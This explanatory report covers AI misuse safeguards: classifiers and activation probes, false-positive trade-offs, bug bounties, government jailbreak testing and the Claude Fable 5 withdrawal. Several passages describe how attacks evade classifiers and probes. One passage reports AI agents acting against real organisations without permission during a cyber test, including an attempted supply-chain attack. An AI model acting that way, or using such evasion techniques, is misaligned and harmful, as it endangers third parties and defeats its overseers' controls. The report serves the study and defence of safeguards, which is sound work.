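The original classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and some attacks made each look harmless on its own. These attacks could also badly damage the model's abilities. Two of them reduced Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, expected attackers to find versions that did less damage, so they built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. It more than halved the rate of serious breaches but cost 50% more to run.

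They then had a less compute-intensive classifier screen all the traffic first. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final system uses a probe for the screening. While a language model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations, which a developer would normally discard. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This adds almost no computation, since the model has already produced the activations. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

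The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system bases its decision on both scores combined. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so a probe and a classifier work better together than two classifiers do.

The table compares the systems. A serious breach is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

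| Anthropic system | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Opus 4 and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original. The 87% is the drop from the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 paper to the new rate of 0.05%. Compared with the updated version of the original design in the table, the drop is only about a third.

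The evidence that the final system is stronger than the original design is also thinner than the evidence that it has lower overhead. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious breach. If it were no stronger than the original, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Outside experts found some for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

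OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that takes more compute examines only the conversations that do. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High risk for both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Low overhead is especially valuable for the cheapest model, because a separate classifier of a given size adds proportionally more to its cost.

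Google has put probes into its Gemini products to detect cyber misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, and consulted Flash only when the probe was uncertain. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

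A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in very long inputs, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Having the probe look for the highest-scoring stretch of text instead reduced the misses to 3%. The improved probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Flash missed 21% of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

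### False positives and the safety margin

Harmful requests are so rare that a classifier with a false-positive rate well below 1% can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.4% blocks about 400,000 harmless requests a day, and one with a rate of 0.05% blocks about 50,000. Even if both catch every harmful request, only about one block in 4,000 is correct for the first classifier and one in 500 for the second. If the company banned every user it blocked, almost all of the banned users would be innocent.

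In the same example, raising the share of harmful requests the company catches from 95% to 99% would stop four more a day. Cutting false positives from 0.4% to 0.05% would spare 350,000 harmless requests. Customers would certainly notice the second improvement but not the first, so the commercial reward comes mostly from reducing false positives, even though the four harmful requests might matter far more. OpenAI advertised both kinds of improvement when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, saying that the model handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

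Work on precision can still improve safety, because a developer with a more precise classifier can lower the threshold and catch more attacks for the same number of complaints. Google's researchers made the trade-off explicit by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because attacks are so rare, each missed attack still counts far more than each wrongly blocked request under this weighting. In the invented example, one extra missed attack a day would count as much as 100,000 extra blocked requests.

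Developers sometimes block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin also limits what minor jailbreaks achieve, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier will often unlock only something in this band, such as a routine programming task.

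Anthropic made the margin much larger than before for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. In cybersecurity, Anthropic aims to block work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware, and to allow debugging and patching. It also blocks some high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, until it has better ways to check who is asking. The margin mostly covers low-risk tasks that help defenders more than attackers, including searching for software flaws that other models could already find, and Fable 5 blocks many of these requests too.

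Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked almost every biology question. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model passed blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. A user whose harmless question was blocked therefore got a somewhat worse answer rather than none. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed that requests were passed to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* nevertheless describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

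Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now get help with laboratory results and school biology, but not with professional virology or drug development.

Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, so the wide margin let it start selling the model sooner. It then had a good commercial reason to narrow the margin, because legitimate users were losing access to what they were paying for. The safeguards also took staff time. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams.

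### Paying people to attack

A developer can't easily hire enough people to try everything an attacker might. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, is a cheap way to get some of that help. In the 2025 human test, Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. The average was so low because most participants never earned a large reward.

People who succeed can earn a much better hourly rate. Anthropic's 2025 programme offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find one could earn $520 an hour. It acknowledged that this would not be enough if jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere, and it hired firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks. In 2026 it added a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, along with a draft scale for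 rating their severity.

Bounties are an imperfect test because the people who take part may differ from real attackers. Sharma and colleagues also noted that participants could collect the bounty for an answer with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Once they reached that threshold, they had little reason to keep improving an attack, whereas someone building a weapon would need the attack to work as well as possible.

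### What classifiers cannot protect

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. In May 2025 it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for Opus 4 to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It argued that occasional access to such jailbreaks would not be enough for a long weapons project.

That argument is reasonable, but a three-month project could still include 9 to 18 such days. An attacker might collect most of the answers on one of those days and then work from a written plan. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how likely this was.

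All of these systems also depend on the developer controlling the service that runs the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without them, and so could anyone who downloaded an open-weight model. This applies even to a probe, which uses the model's own activations, because the person running the model can leave the probe out.

Refusal training stays with a downloaded model, but removing it often takes few resources. Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or make the model "unlearn" it afterwards. Sharma and colleagues point out that unlearning often leaves some of the knowledge behind, and that filtering training data is much less flexible than using a classifier. A developer can retrain a classifier in under an hour when a new threat appears, but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

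## Government institutes that test safeguards

Developers choose most of the people who try to break their safeguards, either by hiring them or by setting the terms of a bounty. Since 2023, a few governments have employed people to do this too. A government team can test models from several competing developers and compare them, whereas a company's red team mostly tests the company's own models. The government team may also have information about weapons and terrorists that officials would not share with a company. But it usually needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

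The UK built the best known of these teams. In June 2023 its science department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the department's new AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the leading developers agreed to cooperate on safety tests, and the institute was testing unreleased models within a few months. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

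### From access to a private report

Before a test, the institute and the company agree on access. The institute asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so it can learn what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. It also asks to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off. In return, it protects the company's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes giving each company and each pre-release test a code name, and keeping lists of the staff who may see the material.

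The institute often has little time before a launch, so it designs its experiments and drafts the report before it receives the model. Under the plan it published in October 2024, automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the tests find something worrying, staff spend a week or two devising attacks for that model. The deepest investigations can take several weeks.

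For the institute's first published results, its researchers attacked the safeguards of four publicly available models in April 2024. They took some harmful questions from HarmBench, a public collection, and privately wrote others that asked for information few people would need for a harmless purpose. They developed one fairly basic attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions and tested it on others. An automated grader, with some help from human experts, judged whether the model had complied.

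Because a jailbreak can make a model less accurate, the researchers also asked harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack. The attack made little difference to the model's accuracy.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024, reported that all four models it tested answered almost every question at least once in five tries when attacked. Without an attack, the most compliant model answered up to 28% of the private questions. The institute replaced the models' names with colours in the published results and gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model.

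In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggested five steps for developers testing their own safeguards. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the safeguards it will use. Next it gathers evidence that they work, with outsiders either producing some of that evidence or checking it. It also plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether all this is sufficient and writes down why. In May the institute added an example safety case for misuse safeguards, meant to make test results easier to act on.

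These steps fill some gaps in the companies' safety frameworks, which are vague about evidence. The steps don't include a pass mark, so two developers could follow them all and accept very different levels of risk.

### Fixing the flaws and testing again

By 2025, government testers were staying involved while developers made repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how testers began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biology, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. It also stopped its system from banning their accounts. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

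The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed parts of the product in response to some and trained its classifiers further in response to others. Several flaws came from the way OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the classifier alone could easily have missed these flaws.

Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many alarms. An ordinary attacker who set off that many would probably have lost his account before he finished, so the safeguards had improved even though they could still be broken.

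Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers from both governments could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close a failed attack had come to working. After they found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than just patching the flaw.

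These two accounts are much better evidence that outside testing changes safeguards than anything published about the 2023 DEF CON event. Both come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, but they describe specific repairs, and OpenAI reports that the UK institute also considered the full system substantially stronger. It is less clear that the institutes created the demand for this work. OpenAI's framework already required adequate safeguards before releasing ChatGPT Agent, and the company's staff and other outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours testing safeguards. The government testers mostly contributed skill to companies that already had a reason to fix the problems the testers found.

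Few outside researchers get this kind of access. In September 2025 the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on programmes that let the public report ways around safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

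They left some hard questions open, including how public such programmes should be and how to handle a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Software companies face a similar problem when their products share a flawed component. With a jailbreak, though, each developer may need a different fix, and the first to announce one could alert attackers to the weakness in the others' models.

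### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The best-known result compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later model's. The table shows this comparison and three others from the same work. The institute did not name any of the models.

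| What the institute compared | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

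The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The figure compares only two models, and the institute doesn't say whether the same developer made both. Two recent models from different developers differed tenfold without a similar gap in time, so some of the 40-fold difference could reflect the choice of models rather than improvement across the industry.

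The 10-minute figure leaves out the time spent inventing the jailbreak, because the expert broke the earlier model with one that was already public. That jailbreak worked on 98% of requests. The later model required a new and complex attack, which worked on 89%. If someone published that attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, called expert time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The time depends on who is attacking and what they have tried before. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours, although a novice could hire or copy an expert.

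The other comparisons better explain why some safeguards are stronger. The same model took 30 times as long to break on biology as on other subjects, so its general intelligence can't explain the difference. Developers had built extra safeguards for biology, such as classifiers focused almost entirely on it. Biology may also be easier to defend than subjects where more of the dangerous requests have harmless uses. The institute also analyzed results from a public competition to attack AI agents that it had run with the security company Gray Swan AI. Models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

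Safeguards improved mostly because companies deliberately worked on particular harms. Better models might also have become harder to jailbreak without pressure from regulators or worried executives. Davies said that people had expected something like this when he entered the field, but that he had not yet seen evidence that it was the main cause. The tests don't show what persuaded the companies to do the work.

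Expert hours will probably become a worse measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026 the institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does most of the searching, a developer needs to know how much computing power an attack takes and how many alerts it triggers, as well as how long an expert must work.

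### The UK institute's wider work in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute also tested a safeguard for open-weight models, which classifiers can't protect. It examined protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. *Updates on AISI's work* reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and selective, but might not survive further training, which anyone with the weights can do.

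Jailbreaks became a smaller part of the published work of the UK AI Security Institute's red team. Five of the seven posts the institute lists for the team in 2025 concern safeguards or misuse. Of the seven listed for 2026, up to late November, only the one on automated jailbreaks does. Most of the other six examine either models acting against their developers' or users' wishes, such as by cheating in tests, or monitors meant to catch such behaviour. The list is only a rough guide to how the team spends its time, and the institute had studied autonomous AI from the start. Still, some of the skill and access that governments wanted for testing misuse now supports research on misalignment.

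In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute changed its security and later published an investigation into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Anyone who tests dangerous abilities also has to contain them, and developers may be less willing to share unreleased models with an institute that can't.

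The institute's grants have mostly supported research on subjects other than jailbreaks. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects in an alignment research programme, with £27 million in total funding from the institute and its partners. An earlier programme on making society more resilient to AI chose 20 projects and offered up to £200,000 for each, so those grants totalled at most £4 million. Alignment research may still help with jailbreaks, since the same training methods affect both.

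Newer institutes can reuse some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute says building its sets of tests took thousands of hours. In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with the Australian AI Safety Institute and to work with it on good testing practice. The agreement could save Australia a lot of time, though it would also spread any mistakes in the British methods.

### The American centre

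The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes. Late that year, it and the UK institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

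The centre's best-documented success is a test of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Its experts found two new vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They combined these with a way of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

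The user here is the victim rather than the attacker, so this isn't misuse in the usual sense, and better refusal of harmful requests would have done little to help him. The attack does fit the centre's focus on security, which NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, describes as protecting "American AI innovations".

Both institutes have tested Chinese models. In July 2026 they jointly reported that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The UK institute separately found that the recent Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

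These tests measured ability, not resistance to jailbreaks, but they suggest how long a safeguard on a closed model remains useful. If OpenAI completely prevented criminals from using its best model for hacking, they could probably download a similarly capable model within about half a year and cheaply remove its refusals. The delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", still gives defenders time to fix their software, but it seems to be getting shorter for cyber misuse.

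The American centre itself had a turbulent 2026. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By October the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change matches President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

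The change in who directs the centre's staff could matter more than the name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and its national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described staff as already reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

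Being close to the president could give the centre more influence over companies, but politicians may also press it to go easy on favoured developers or be harsh on foreign ones. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no good way to tell whether that is happening.

### Testing by permission

The UK institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary too. Its most valuable tests depend on prototypes, internal documents and staff time that a developer could stop providing. That gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. It still seems willing to publish bad news, since it has reported breaking every system it tested.

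More developers have been taking part. Google DeepMind expanded its research agreement with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with it on testing safeguards. However, a company with weak safeguards has less reason to volunteer. The institute does not present its tests as a guarantee, and in 2024 it considered the science too immature for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe.

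Anonymous results probably make companies more willing to take part, but they also spare the worst performers embarrassment. A customer who read that one recent model took 30 minutes to break and another took five hours could not tell which one they were using. FAR AI, which is not part of any government, named the models it tested in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it would cost to jailbreak four of them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

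## Cyber misuse and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that withstood FAR AI's tests in July 2026, had recently spent nearly three weeks off the market because of a reported jailbreak. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the model, the US Commerce Department restricted it using export controls, which the government had never before applied to an AI model, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The jailbreak concerned hacking, where it is particularly hard to decide what a safeguard should block.

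### Why defenders need the same help as attackers

Many people have a good reason to look for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in, because they need to repair them before someone else finds them, whereas very few have a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent in bulk. An engineer might give a model the code of a hospital's booking system and ask where an intruder could break in. A thief with a copy of the code could ask the same question, and a correct answer would be just as useful to him.

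The engineer will probably ask next for a patch, and the thief for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A classifier can allow the first request and block the second. But attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch itself, as Anthropic points out. Professional testers need exploits too, and a classifier can't reliably tell from the text of a request who is asking or who authorised the work.

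Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and as a safety margin it also blocks many easier searches. This threshold changes whenever another company releases a better model. It is also awkward to enforce, because it is hard to know how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

A developer can instead restrict who uses a model. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos, its strongest model for hacking, only to selected organisations. *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), warns that the model could find vulnerabilities with little human direction and often turn them into exploits, leaving public agencies less time to patch their systems. Restricted access lets defenders start patching before the model is more widely available.

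In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards. OpenAI has similarly promised "trusted access" for qualified defenders in biology.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 2 June President Trump signed the order asking for voluntary government tests up to 30 days before release. The order also created a clearinghouse where federal agencies handle software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it had been working with officials on the order's approach for weeks. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, too soon for a 30-day review that began with the order to have finished.

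Within days, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

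The department's directive barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

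Banning foreigners was an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use one just as well. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who had little need for a jailbreak because their version had fewer safeguards. Export law may have been the quickest tool available.

The government did not publish the directive or explain its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. It also contrasts the order with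 the administration's earlier vocal support for a hands-off approach to AI model exports.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Testing under the 2 June order was voluntary, but Anthropic restored Fable 5 only after the government had approved it.

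### How serious was the jailbreak?

The administration gave the public very little evidence. According to CNAS, the administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic said at first that it had received only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Anthropic later reviewed the Amazon researchers' report with Amazon and the government. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

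If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept offering throughout. This is good evidence about the examples in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that gets a model to do an easy search might also get it to do a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but most outsiders can't check this.

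At least one outside critic was also unconvinced that the worries about Fable 5's cyber abilities were well founded. The newsletter article *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that the example did not show the familiarity with AI's hacking abilities that a big technology company's security team ought to have.

Other models had known jailbreaks too. CNAS reports that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer, more autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed these attacks in the document describing Fable 5, but said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

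If a government withdrew every model with a known jailbreak, very few would remain on sale. In the same month as the directive, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

Treating Fable 5 more strictly than GPT-5.5 could still be reasonable, because Anthropic describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a serious jailbreak could release more dangerous abilities. But this argument requires evidence that this jailbreak came close to releasing them, and the department offered none publicly.

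Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out, and says the department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and whether other companies' models also posed it. The controls were lifted quickly, which is consistent with a genuine but narrow security concern.

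### What Anthropic changed and promised

During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI testers examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the testers were right about the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker.

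The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's safeguards switched a conversation to Opus 4.8 when the writer of Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, was using the model to look up research on jailbreaks.

Requests that match the reported technique also go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, and it has a narrower safety margin than Fable 5. The fix therefore probably kept very little from attackers. Its main effect was to get the model back on sale, but it also interrupted programmers more often.

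The episode is an unusually clear example of outside pressure changing technical work. A specific report reached the government, and within three weeks Anthropic had built a specific safeguard. But Anthropic had made its larger investment before the launch, when it doubled its cyber-safeguards staff.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would work alongside the government's testers. When someone found a significant jailbreak, Anthropic would quickly tell the relevant officials and let them test the fix. It also promised dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research, but gave no figures for either.

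These promises go further than the June order, which contains only requests. They also made commercial sense. Bove points out that Anthropic had recently filed to go public, and that investors would dislike the risk of the government switching off its models at will. Anthropic said that the rules should become law and apply equally to all frontier developers, which would put the same burden on its rivals.

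### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Researchers who report jailbreaks had the same problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR AI, which he leads, but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

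Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
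|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
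| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is already public or very easy to find |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4, and a score of 0 makes the overall rating CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that worked every time but produced only textbook material could score highly overall. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 when it comes from ordinary tutorials.

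The total sets a minimum level, which an assessor may raise but never lower. An assessor might do so, for example, if a narrow or unreliable technique has uncovered a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose a jailbroken model had found it that month and, as Anthropic assumes, no other tool could have. The capability gain would be large, so the assessor would go on to the other axes. The jailbreak would score zero for breadth if it worked only on this flaw, and zero for discoverability if the person who found it had kept it confidential. The total might look modest, but the assessor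 could raise the level because the flaw affected so many programs.

If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the scoring stops at CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

OpenAI's safety framework, by contrast, keeps the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline for biology and chemistry. Today's tools are a better baseline for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, since there is little point in rushing to block something anyone can get elsewhere. But a fall in the number of severe jailbreaks on this scale would not show that hacking had become less dangerous, because the fall could result from improvements in freely available models.

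On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would score at or near zero for capability gain, and quite possibly rate CJS-0. The government evidently thought it was more serious. With the scale, the two sides would have had shared terms in June, but they would still have disagreed about capability gain, the first axis. Scoring one instead of zero on that axis lets all the other axes count, so the rating depends heavily on who does the scoring and what evidence they can see.

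### Who should do the scoring

Resilient Cyber objects to letting the companies whose models are being assessed maintain the standard, and wants a body such as OWASP, which publishes widely used rankings of software risks, to do it instead. Its writer is a founding member of an OWASP project that scores AI vulnerabilities, so the recommendation is not neutral, but software companies that rated their own flaws would face the same doubts about neutrality.

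The article's other main criticism comes from experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its own. CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using them as the basis for federal repair deadlines. Anthropic's draft scale similarly has no axis for what the jailbroken model is used for, although a jailbreak matters much less in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's live systems.

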